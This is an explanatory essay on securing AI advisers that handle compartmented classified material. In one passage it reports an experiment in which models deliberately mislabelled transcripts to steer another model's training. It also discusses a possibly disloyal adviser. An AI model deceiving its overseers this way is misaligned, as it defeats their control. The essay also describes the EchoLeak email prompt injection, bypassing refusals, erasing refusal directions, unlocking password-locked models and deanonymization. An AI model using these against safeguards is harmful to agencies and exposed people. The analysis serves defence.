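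One reasonable arrangement lets the model refuse requests that the filter allows, but not override the filter's refusals. The model could then question an Iraq analyst's request for a colleague's travel records, even if the labels permit it. If the model's judgment failed, the analyst would still get nothing that the labels prohibit.

### Two failures in an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's email, files and chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending the victim an email. The victim didn't have to click on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

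The official entry for EchoLeak, reproduced in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. According to the entry, EchoLeak "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". Dissent's *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts* (2025) noted that Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it.

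A filter on the user's permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the victim was allowed to read both the hostile email and the private files. The attack worked because text from a stranger could influence what Copilot did with those files. Aim's researchers argued that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to "relate to privileged data", according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The rules in FIDES are designed to prevent this, but they must cover every route by which data can leave.

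Microsoft's record of the flaw, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, lists Copilot as a service that runs only on Microsoft's computers, so customers had to rely on the company to fix the flaw. A classified network cut off from the internet would give an outsider fewer ways to get data out, but hostile text could still arrive in captured documents.

On 21 January 2026, Microsoft first detected that Copilot's chat feature was summarizing emails labeled confidential, even when organizations had set a rule to keep Copilot from processing them. A fault in Copilot caused this, with no attacker involved. Microsoft told administrators that Copilot had "incorrectly processed" the emails, according to a notice quoted in Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*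 reports that the fault affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes. Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February, almost three weeks after detection, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Copilot showed one person's email to another, so the harm may have been small. But the code failed to apply the rule in two folders, even though the rule and the labels were correct. An agency could look for such gaps by putting harmless test documents with restrictive labels in every folder and regularly asking the adviser about them.

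Even when the rule works, it can also reveal that protected material exists. Office365ITPros tested it after the repair with a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That reply is helpful in an ordinary office, but in an intelligence agency it would confirm that the project exists.

### When the labels are wrong

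All of these filters depend on correctly labelled documents. If a document's label is too low, none of them will keep it from people who shouldn't see it. A label that is too high hides the document from people who need it, and label tracking spreads the error to the adviser's answers. For example, if someone marks a routine flight schedule Top Secret, every answer an adviser writes after reading it also becomes Top Secret.

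If the system treats unlabeled documents as unrestricted, one forgotten label can cause a leak. If it treats them as highly restricted, advisers lose access to much ordinary material, including old scans and notes. It is probably best to withhold unlabeled documents from advisers until someone has checked them, and to start by checking the ones that searches would return most often.

The Defense Department admits that people classify information badly. In the memo behind its October 2026 pilot, it blamed existing procedures for incorrect classifications and for trapping "vital data in stovepipes", DefenseScoop reported. The Air Force said in an August notice that hundreds of officials who can classify information rely on outdated software. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a technical report on using AI to mark Defense Department documents, Gelbard and Hamilton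 estimate that manual classification takes millions of hours of labour.

The pilot would use the Automated Classification Management Environment, described in the memo as a suite of "artificial intelligence-aided tools", for some of this work. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the department was introducing the system, presumably in the small first deployment ordered in the memo. When DefenseScoop asked which AI models the pilot would use, the Pentagon did not immediately answer.

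There is a good case for trying automated classification. Josh Wallin, a think-tank fellow, told DefenseScoop that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. Software could also apply the same guide to every document, while two officials might mark the same paragraph differently. But a model that learns from past markings will learn the over-classification in them. Wallin also warned that automation could speed up misclassification, and he questioned how short the pilot seemed.

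Using an AI to assign these labels creates a further problem if they decide what AI advisers may read, because the AI then helps set the limits on AI access. It could let an adviser read a restricted document by marking it too low, or hide evidence of an adviser's mistakes from investigators by marking it too high. Neither would break an access rule, because the filters would be working as designed.

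No public evidence suggests that a model has done this in government. But in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, models mislabelled transcripts to influence another model's training, which shows that some models will give a false label because of its consequences. An outside adversary could also try to cause a false label by hiding instructions in a document telling the software to mark it as harmless.

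An agency could reduce the risk by using a different developer's model for labelling than for advice, and by mixing documents whose correct labels it already knows into those being labelled. It should also require an official's approval to lower a label, since wrongly lowering one is the hardest mistake to reverse once people have read the document. A raised label could take effect at once, with a later review to catch over-classification.

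Approval will be difficult at this scale. If 1,000 officials divided the department's paper backlog, each would have about 140,000 pages. They would have to concentrate on the most sensitive material and a random sample of the rest, and the AI should not choose the sample.

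## Enforcing compartments in a model trained on secrets

Filters on retrieval don't restrict what a model learned in training. A model trained on the reports about the Chinese assets could give the Iraq analyst the assets' names without opening a file. American agencies seem to have avoided this problem so far by not training on secrets. ClearanceJobs (2024) reported that a Microsoft system for the intelligence agencies could read files but not learn from them. Jim Purtilo, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the site that such a system risked "spilling important tells to its other users".

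### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review cited a US defence official in reporting that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes the report, which named OpenAI and xAI as possible participants. The report was the first known indication that makers of large language models might train on such data. Earlier contracts covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data.

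The training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. Before using anything classified, the department planned to test how well models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

These terms protect the Pentagon's data from the company, but they don't protect one compartment from another. Owning the data also doesn't settle who controls the trained weights. Those weights would combine the company's product with the government's secrets, so neither side could safely let the other keep them.

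It is unclear whether any classified training has begun. The War Department release on the May agreements describes deploying models on classified networks and doesn't mention training them there. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, would run its cloud in data centres accredited for compartmented intelligence. Those computers could train models or just run finished ones.

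The department's contracts are more suggestive. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. All four call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses that include intelligence analysis, and they allow the companies to receive test datasets based on military work. An amendment from February 2026 lets OpenAI place engineers in military commands. "Refinement" could mean further training, or only better prompts and software around the model. The government blacked out its descriptions of the later deliverables, which might have clarified the meaning.

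There are good reasons for such training. A model trained on thousands of intercepts may learn jargon and patterns that it would not find in a handful of retrieved passages. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, has published an argument for fine-tuning models inside secure networks, partly to reduce errors. Its answer to the problem of trust is "you don't trust the AI. You trust the system," meaning that the network's isolation prevents leaks and careful selection of the training data limits what the model learns.

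An isolated network protects secrets from outsiders, but Hanssen and Manning were insiders. Isolation does not stop an Iraq analyst who works on the network from seeing the China reports. Selecting the training data helps only if the agency selects a separate set for each compartment and keeps the resulting models apart.

Training on secrets would also make a supplier harder to replace, because the agency would have to repeat the training with any new model. The department promised in May to build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", and Emil Michael, its technology chief, has said that the leading company may change every month, according to Vincent.

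### Why nobody can lock or remove one report

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts the weights to make the correct piece more likely. In its simplest form, each adjustment is:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L(old weights, text)

Here L measures the prediction error, ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Training on one report changes an enormous number of weights slightly, and training on later reports changes the same weights again. Each change also depends on the weights left by all the earlier ones. An agency therefore can't remove a report from the model by subtracting its contribution.

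Under the rules for combining labels, the weights would belong to every compartment in the training data. Only officials admitted to all of those compartments could use the model, and if it were trained on the whole agency's files, there might be no such officials. Any looser arrangement depends on users being unable to extract what the model learned from compartments they haven't been admitted to.

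Users can often extract secrets from a model that was trained on them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by sampling its output and picking out the passages most likely to be memorized. Some included people's names and phone numbers, and some had appeared in only one training document. A single mention of a human source could therefore be enough to expose that person, although models memorize repeated text much more readily. Intelligence reports contain a lot of repeated text because analysts copy important findings from one report into the next.

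Safeguards on commercial models do not reliably prevent them from reproducing their training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it. Without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. These rates are a poor guide to how much of a secret report a model would reproduce, because a famous novel appears in training data far more often. The results do show that a model can refuse to reproduce text that is still in its weights.

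The risk extends to the model's weights. Breaking Defense (2024) noted that the Pentagon must protect models trained on its data as well as the data, because someone could reverse-engineer the models. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a thumb drive. A thief could then query the model for months without leaving any record on the agency's network.

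Developers have tried to remove knowledge from trained models through unlearning, which usually means further training that penalizes the model for producing the unwanted facts. The model stops giving the answers, but the facts often remain in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining unlearned models on some of the unwanted facts, then asking about others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models answered these with 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

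Ordinary maintenance can also undo unlearning. Operators often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper computers. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that unlearning methods meant to preserve a model's general usefulness left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. Rounding the weights to four bits each raised that to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding erased much of the change.

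Deeb and Roger also warned that facts added in a late round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from a model's original training. The Pentagon's secrets would be added late, so the 88% may overstate the danger. Still, an agency that must be certain a report is gone has to discard the weights trained on it and train again from an earlier copy. How practical that is depends on how many weights must be discarded.

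### A separate model for each combination

An agency that wants to train on secrets could build a separate model for each combination of compartments, build a small removable part for each compartment, or train one model on everything and control what it reveals. With ten compartments, an official is either in or out of each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, including membership of none. Half of them include Iraq. The three designs then compare as follows:

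| Design | What the agency maintains | What it retrains for one new Iraq report | Are forbidden secrets in the weights that answer the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Up to 1,024 models | Up to 512 models | No |
| Removable parts | 10 parts and one clean model | 1 part | No |
| One shared model | 1 model | 1 model | Yes |

Separate models combine the strongest protection with the best advice. A model trained only on Iraq and Nuclear reports can't repeat a China report, however cleverly someone asks, though it might infer something similar from its training data. It can also connect the Iraq and Nuclear material because it learned them together.

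An agency would need fewer than 1,024 models, because it only has to cover the combinations of compartments that its officials hold, such as the 21 labels in Sandhu's example. Training 21 models is feasible for a large agency. But each new report would require an update to every model whose users are cleared to read it, and an official admitted to an unusual set of compartments would have to wait for a new model. This design suits a few stable groups, such as everyone who works on one special access program.

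### An adapter for each compartment

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. The developer leaves the original model alone and trains only the adapter. In the common method, called low-rank adaptation, a block of original weights W becomes

W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner blocks. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With B 64 columns wide and A 64 rows high, the two contain about 524,000, or 3% as many. Software can add BA when an Iraq analyst logs in and take it away when the analyst leaves.

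*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) applied this to access control. In its example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's adapters cover patient records and the finance officer's cover payroll and supplies, so the same base model answers the cardiologist from patients' payments and the finance officer from the hospital's expenses.

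The experiment treated 21 websites, with about a million pages in all, as separate compartments. Each of four base models with about 7 billion weights (Falcon, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral) had a separate adapter trained on each site. A separate program compared each query with samples from the 21 sites, ranked the adapters by relevance and excluded any the user wasn't allowed to use.

They then gave the model the first half of a page and measured how well it predicted the second half. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it knew the text by heart. These were the results:

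| Base model | Best-ranked adapter, all available | Best-ranked adapter, correct one withheld | Top two adapters averaged, all available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Withholding the adapter made the models much worse at completing the restricted pages. What they could still predict presumably came from general knowledge of English and of similar websites. This protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves, because the weights trained on the restricted pages are absent. Hidden instructions in a captured document can't attach an adapter if ordinary software controls which ones are loaded.

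The results in the last column are much less encouraging. Three of the four models did worse with two averaged adapters than with the right adapter withheld, even though the pair included the right one more than 80% of the time. Averaging every permitted adapter also gave poor results. So although ten adapters can express 1,024 sets of permissions, an official admitted to both Iraq and Nuclear may not get an adviser that knows both subjects at once.

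Using only the best-ranked adapter avoids the averaging, but the ranking program picked the right one only 69% to 81% of the time. A wrong choice gives the user a worse answer but doesn't leak anything, because the program can't choose a forbidden adapter. Fleshman and colleagues suggest generating several answers from single adapters and from mixtures, then having another program choose among them. That could help when the answer lies in one compartment, but would help little when a question needs facts from two.

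In *SecureLLM* (2024), Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues fine-tuned models separately on the layouts of different databases, then asked for queries that needed more than one database. Existing ways of combining the fine-tunings failed at this. In *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues compared using one adapter per compartment, merging the adapters, and training a new adapter on all the data that a group of users may see. The last option lets the adapter learn connections between compartments. The agency needs an adapter for every combination in use, just as it would need a separate model for each, but an adapter costs much less.

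In a related design, *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) gave each data owner a larger removable part, called an expert, to train without sharing its data. They tested models of up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks, with seven datasets standing in for private ones. Combining the experts improved performance by 41% on average over the model trained only on public data, and beat earlier merging methods by about 10%. An operator can leave out any expert without retraining the rest. These results suggest that simple averaging, rather than removable parts in general, probably caused the collapse in the *AdapterSwap* results. However, none of the seven datasets was secret, and most of the tasks didn't require combining facts from two owners.

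Removing a report is also far easier with adapters. The agency deletes the adapter that learned from it and trains a new one on the remaining reports. When Fleshman and colleagues removed pages this way, the models became much worse at completing them. Each adapter needed only one graphics processor to train, and adapters for smaller groups of documents trained faster. Splitting a compartment into several adapters would therefore make removals quicker, but there would be more adapters to choose among.

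The guarantee that a secret is absent has conditions. The base model must be clean, so an agency can't start from one that learned secrets in an earlier project. Developers must train each adapter directly on that base model, not on top of another compartment's adapter. Documents must be in the right compartments before training. If someone files a China report under Iraq, correcting the label fixes retrieval at once, but the Iraq adapter keeps the secret until the agency replaces it. Where a compartment has both Secret and Top Secret reports, it needs an adapter for each level, which would make twenty in all.

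Adapters also need the same protection as the documents they were trained on. An adapter for a small model may be only a few hundred megabytes, so it is even easier to steal than a full model. Each adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, so an agency with three model suppliers would need thirty adapters for ten compartments.

Labels accumulate here as they do in retrieval, so an answer written with the Iraq and Nuclear adapters attached must carry both labels. The agency should attach only the adapters the current task requires, and clear the context whenever it removes one.

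### One shared model that withholds

Training one model on everything avoids most of this inconvenience. The model can connect facts across all ten compartments, and a change in someone's permissions takes effect immediately. The agency then has to make the model behave as if it didn't know anything the current user isn't allowed to see.

One way is to put the user's permissions in the prompt and train the model to answer accordingly. Another is activation steering, which changes the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Developers compare those numbers when the model discusses China reports and when it declines to, and use the difference to calculate a steering vector, v. Whenever the Iraq analyst asks a question, software changes the internal state h to

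h + αv

where α sets the strength. Too low a setting lets secrets through, and too high a setting spoils unrelated answers. Steering has an advantage over a prompt because the analyst can't argue with it or type over it. But the China reports are still in the weights.

Experiments suggest that training a model to withhold secrets according to a user's permissions is fragile. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. This resembles training a model to discuss China only when the user's permissions include it. Retraining on a few good examples of a hidden skill was often enough to make the model show it without the password, and sometimes also unlocked skills that had different passwords. Likewise,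 retraining an agency's model on a few answers about Iraq might also release its answers about China.

Steering can also stop a model from refusing. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, they found one direction in the internal state that largely controlled whether the model refused harmful requests, and erasing it stopped most refusals. A steering vector that makes a model withhold secrets could give an attacker a similar direction to erase.

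The Iraq analyst couldn't carry out either attack through a chat window, because both require retraining the model or altering its internal state. The engineers who maintain the model could, as could anyone who stole its weights. People in similar technical roles defeated the safeguards in the Snowden and Schulte cases. Ordinary users could still try rephrasing the same question thousands of times, and the extraction of whole books from commercial models shows that repeated attempts can work.

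A compromise is to limit how strongly any one set of secrets affects the output. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2024) trains two models on documents with different access restrictions and combines their predictions with an average that stays close to the lower one. Suppose the model trained on China reports gives an asset's name a 50% chance of being the next word, and the other model gives it 0.01%. An ordinary average would be about 25%. The harmonic mean, one of the averages the method can use, is about 0.02% before the software rescales the probabilities to total 100%. Military jargon that both models have learned stays likely.

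This method could produce a useful general adviser for people who belong to none of the compartments, since it learns the language the reports share and suppresses the secrets specific to each. It limits the chance of a leak but doesn't rule one out, and it fails if the asset's name appears in both models' training data. It also hides the name from the China analyst, who is entitled to see it and would need another model or the original file.

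If the adviser itself might be disloyal, hiding secrets from the user solves only part of the problem. A shared model whose answers never mention China can still use the China reports to decide which Iraq intercept to rank first or which office to warn. A model without the China adapter can't use facts it never learned, even if it is disloyal.

For this reason, an agency shouldn't rely on steering or trained refusals to separate compartments. They are more suitable within a single compartment, where everyone is cleared for the material and a failure would expose a colleague's travel records rather than a human source. The names and places that would do the most damage if leaked probably shouldn't go into any weights. An agency could remove those details from the training data, train an adapter on how analysts in a compartment read intercepts or satellite images, and have the adviser retrieve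 the facts when a cleared official asks. Even then, the skill may be sensitive, because a model that is very good at spotting one type of submarine reveals something about what the satellites can see.

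## Secrets assembled from permitted pieces

Controls on retrieval and training keep an adviser away from documents that contain a secret, but they do much less to protect a secret that can be pieced together from several permitted documents. For example, an adviser might work out which embassy employee is a covert officer from a travel roster, a parking list and an old staff directory, without breaking any access rule.

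Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items don't, and that association or relationship meets the standards for classification. But someone has to notice the connection first. An AI adviser on GenAI.mil, where classified documents are forbidden, could assemble a classified fact from routine paperwork, and no marking on the sources would warn the user.

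### The mosaic theory and its critics

The rule is based on the mosaic theory, which holds that harmless pieces of information can become sensitive when combined. American agencies mostly use it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records.

In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for the Army's resource ratings for all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the release of the ratings, partly because 168 people could each have asked about one unit. An appeals court reversed the order, accepting the Army's argument that the full set was more sensitive than its parts.

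The legal scholar David Pozen traced the theory's history in a 2005 Yale Law Journal note. He accepted that the theory is basically sound, but argued that agencies apply it in ways nobody can disprove and that it invites abuse. A judge who doesn't know what else an adversary has can't easily say that one more document would be harmless. The civil liberties lawyer Jaffer (2010) similarly wrote in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that the government usually offers it as an argument for secrecy.

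Agencies can apply that argument very broadly. Boing Boing (2013) reported that the FBI was resisting a researcher's requests for some 350,000 documents, arguing that together they formed a mosaic whose release could "significantly and irreparably damage national security". The researcher later sued for records of how the FBI used this mosaic theory. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found that the FBI had not adequately explained its handling of that request.

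Some of the most detailed criticism came from Quist (1991), a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a nuclear site in Tennessee. His *Classification of Compilations of Information* argues that a compilation of unclassified items should stay unclassified if the compiler adds nothing of substance. An adversary can collect and compile the same items, so classifying the result wastes money and damages credibility without protecting anything. If the assembled picture really is secret, Quist reasoned, at least one of the pieces should have been classified from the start.

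Quist's rule is clear, and it discourages agencies from making up mosaics after someone asks for a document. It also requires a lot of foresight, because officials must assume that every reader is an expert who knows all the related unclassified material. Few readers in 1991 came close to that, but an AI adviser with a good search tool does. Officials who classified documents with an ordinary reader in mind may therefore have left many key pieces unprotected.

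### What subtraction can reveal

Suppose an analyst is allowed to know that 41 officers work in a region and that 38 of them do not have a certain type of cover. The number who have it is secret, but the analyst can work it out by subtracting 38 from 41. If the analyst has two lists of names instead of totals, removing the names on the shorter list from the longer one identifies the three officers.

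Security labels don't prevent readers from assembling a secret out of documents they are allowed to see. If two documents on Iraq are labeled Secret, a document combining them is also labeled Secret, even if together they reveal something Top Secret.

Human reviewers can't check every combination either. For n documents, the numbers of pairs and triples are

n(n − 1)/2 and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6.

A set of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A reviewer who took one minute to check each would need about four years of full-time work for the pairs and almost 1,400 years for the triples. One more document would add another 1,000 pairs and 499,500 triples.

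Database researchers studied this problem long before language models existed. Many databases of personal records gave out totals but refused to answer any question that matched too few people. In *The Tracker* (1979), Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that users could almost always get around this rule by widening a forbidden question to include other people, then subtracting those people from the total.

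In the example, suppose the database refuses any count below 5 or above 36, so the analyst can't ask for the 38 or the 41. The analyst can still ask four permitted questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many officers speak Arabic? | 20 |
| How many do not? | 21 |
| How many have the cover or speak Arabic? | 21 |
| How many have the cover or do not speak Arabic? | 23 |

The last two answers add up to 44 because they include each officer with the cover twice and everyone else once. The first two add up to 41, so the difference is again 3.

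Rounding helps with totals. To the nearest ten, 41 and 38 are both 40, so subtracting one from the other doesn't reveal the difference of 3. But an agency can't round names, and a planner who needs to know how many officers to evacuate can't use a rounded total.

Teresa Lunt, in *Aggregation and Inference* (1989), argued that researchers had confused several problems that need different remedies. In some cases, the secret is a link between two harmless facts, such as a person and a project, and a database designer can store that link in a separate table with a higher classification label. In others, the secret depends on quantity. One entry in an intelligence agency's phone directory may be harmless while the whole directory reveals how the agency is organized, and there is no obvious limit to set on how many entries a user may see. In both cases, the database has no record of what its users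 have learned elsewhere.

### What language models can piece together

A model can combine hints that appeared only in its training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five well-known cities invented names such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between these cities and others at least 2,000 kilometres away. None of the statements matched an invented name to a real one. When the researchers asked for the real names, the model gave the right one 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

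An agency that removes the names of human sources from its training data therefore can't assume the model doesn't know them. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. That judgment is more than two years old, and GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

Most of the newer experiments test whether a model can identify a person from scattered text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and did not name the rest. Each profile cost $1 to $4.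 Users who link to their LinkedIn pages are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to stay anonymous.

The same researchers measured how much each extra piece of information helps to identify someone. They split the film reviews of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles per person and had models match the halves, tuning the system so that 90% of its matches were right. It correctly matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

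Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested newer models on 822 invented interviews, each based on public facts about a real person. The models had up to ten web searches to name the person, and the best five configurations succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases. Three models with downloadable weights also identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, so cutting an adviser off from the internet would not have prevented those identifications.

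In these experiments someone asked the model to find the person, but Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that models sometimes do so unasked. The researchers wrote pairs of tables, one anonymous and one with customer identities, that had exactly one person in common. They gave the models ordinary analytical tasks, such as checking whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. An adviser reconciling an embassy's travel claims with its door records could likewise expose a covert officer without anyone intending it.

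None of this work used state secrets, and the tables held only ten people each, so the rates don't predict how often an adviser would uncover a classified fact. But the experiments do show that the skill, which used to take a specialist, is now easy to obtain. Ko and colleagues repeated a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings. Given two slightly altered ratings from one person and a pool of 1,000 users, GPT-5 picked the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original purpose-built program and 53% for Claude 4.5.

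### Where the pieces meet

In the simplest case, an AI adviser reads hundreds of files that one analyst is allowed to open but would never have time to read, and finds a connection between them. Finding such connections is one of the main reasons to have an adviser, so an agency can't forbid it without giving up much of the benefit.

The pieces can also come from different users' questions, where no filter on documents would catch them. Suppose one official asks a shared adviser about helicopter ranges, another about the layout of a foreign hospital, and a third about doctors who have treated hostages. Each question is routine for the person who asked it, but together they suggest a rescue mission that perhaps twenty people are supposed to know about.

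Stored memory lets the pieces accumulate over time. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. The agent combined details from different conversations with public records and correctly named one member of a group of at most 12 people. That was its only confirmed success, and most of the conversations led only to a broad set of candidates. A government adviser that kept years of an official's questions would have many more details to combine.

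A model with memory can also bring up an old fact in the wrong conversation. The benchmark CIMemories, as *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes it, gives a model 100 or more facts about an invented person's health, finances and relationships. It then tests whether the model includes inappropriate facts in tasks such as applying for a bank loan. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 69% for leading models. That result concerns facts the model already held, not ones it inferred, but a model that misjudges when to mention someone's illness could also misjudge when to mention a government operation it had inferred.

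Cooperating agents can assemble a secret that none of them has alone. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave several AI agents one table each. In one example, separate tables held customers' names, their purchases and their insurance claims. Someone who questioned all three agents could work out that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was secretly monitoring his heart. Government departments could easily build something similar, with one agent for personnel, another for travel and a third for payments.

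The researchers wrote 119 scenarios, some with a harmful goal and some with a harmless one. The questioner was another AI, which they gave a correct plan, so the results are close to a worst case. For two of the models they tested as defenders, these are the percentages of harmful scenarios in which the questioner failed and of harmless ones in which it succeeded:

| What the defending agents used | Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmful blocked | Gemini 2.5 Pro: harmless answered | GPT-5: harmful blocked | GPT-5: harmless answered |
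|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own table only | 34.1 | 65.9 | 70.5 | 63.6 |
| Plus a list of dangerous combinations | 33.7 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.4 |
| Plus the history of questions | 39.1 | 73.9 | 92.1 | 64.0 |
| Plus an estimate of what the questioner knows | 96.6 | 52.9 | 94.2 | 61.6 |
| Shared histories and a vote, with any agent able to block | 89.9 | 69.7 | 88.0 | 66.3 |

With GPT-5, keeping a history of questions was enough to block most harmful attempts without blocking any more of the harmless ones. It helped little with Gemini, which seems to have also needed a prompt to consider what the questioner could do with the answers. Sharing histories between agents worked well for both models, but it gives every agent a record of what someone asked the others, which would give a disloyal agent the pieces of the secret.

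### Which defences help

Separate copies of the model are the best protection against combining what different users ask. If the officials planning the rescue each use a copy with its own context, memory and logs, no copy sees all three questions. German describes government systems that already work roughly like this: each analyst's tasks have a separate document library, and the software often erases sessions afterwards. Separation does not help in the first case, in which one analyst's permitted files contain all the pieces.

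Limits on memory work in a similar way. An agency can keep a separate memory for each task, delete it when the task ends, and check who will read an answer before any remembered text enters the context. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a similar check for assistants with several audiences. Users then have to explain themselves again, which is a minor inconvenience for a travel query but a bigger one for a three-year investigation.

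Query budgets, which cap how many questions a user or agent may ask, protect less than they appear to. Subtracting 38 from 41 takes two questions, and the version with Arabic speakers takes four. Wen and Li's models still identified almost half of the people with a budget of ten searches. Models that searched in several rounds did no better than some that sent all their queries at once. A budget does slow bulk copying like Manning's and Snowden's. But as the judge in the Army case recognized, several people can divide the questions among themselves, so an agency would have to count questions by subject as well as by person.

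Removing sensitive details before the model reads a document helps more, if the agency removes the right ones. Wen and Li tried several methods on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. The average success rates across 12 configurations were:

| Defence | People identified (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1 |
| Masking names of people, places and organizations | 62.0 |
| Masking and then paraphrasing | 45.9 |
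| Removing the passages that earlier attacks had relied on | 35.1 |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2 |
| Telling the model to protect privacy | 21.6 |

Masking names did little because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a date. Adding false details worked better, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. An intelligence agency could hardly use this method, because its own analysts would be working from falsified files.

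The privacy instruction had the best average, but identification rates ranged from 0% to 58% depending on the model. The instruction mostly changed what the models wrote rather than what they found out. In 37% of cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, yet it had retrieved the right person's name in 62% of the interviews and usually went on to describe the evidence.

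This is a serious problem for output review, in which a person or program checks each answer before it goes out, because a reviewer would have passed many of those answers. Output review may be enough if the worry is a careless leak to the user, provided the reviewer also looks for descriptions that identify the person. It isn't enough if the worry is leverage, because the adviser can act on a name without writing it. Reviewers therefore need to see what the adviser searched for and retrieved as well as what it wrote. They also need to look at a series of answers together, since each of the two totals is harmless alone.

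### Putting a mosaic claim to the test

Pozen's and Quist's objections apply to AI advisers too. An agency could deny an adviser almost everything, or classify its summaries of public documents, on the grounds that any two files might reveal something together. If the pieces are already on the open web, a foreign intelligence service can run its own model on them, and restricting the agency's adviser would mainly keep the agency from learning what its adversaries could already know.

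The objection is weaker for information that is unclassified but not public, such as staff rosters, and for secrets whose pieces are spread across one compartment. The adviser already has those pieces, while an adversary has to steal them before combining them.

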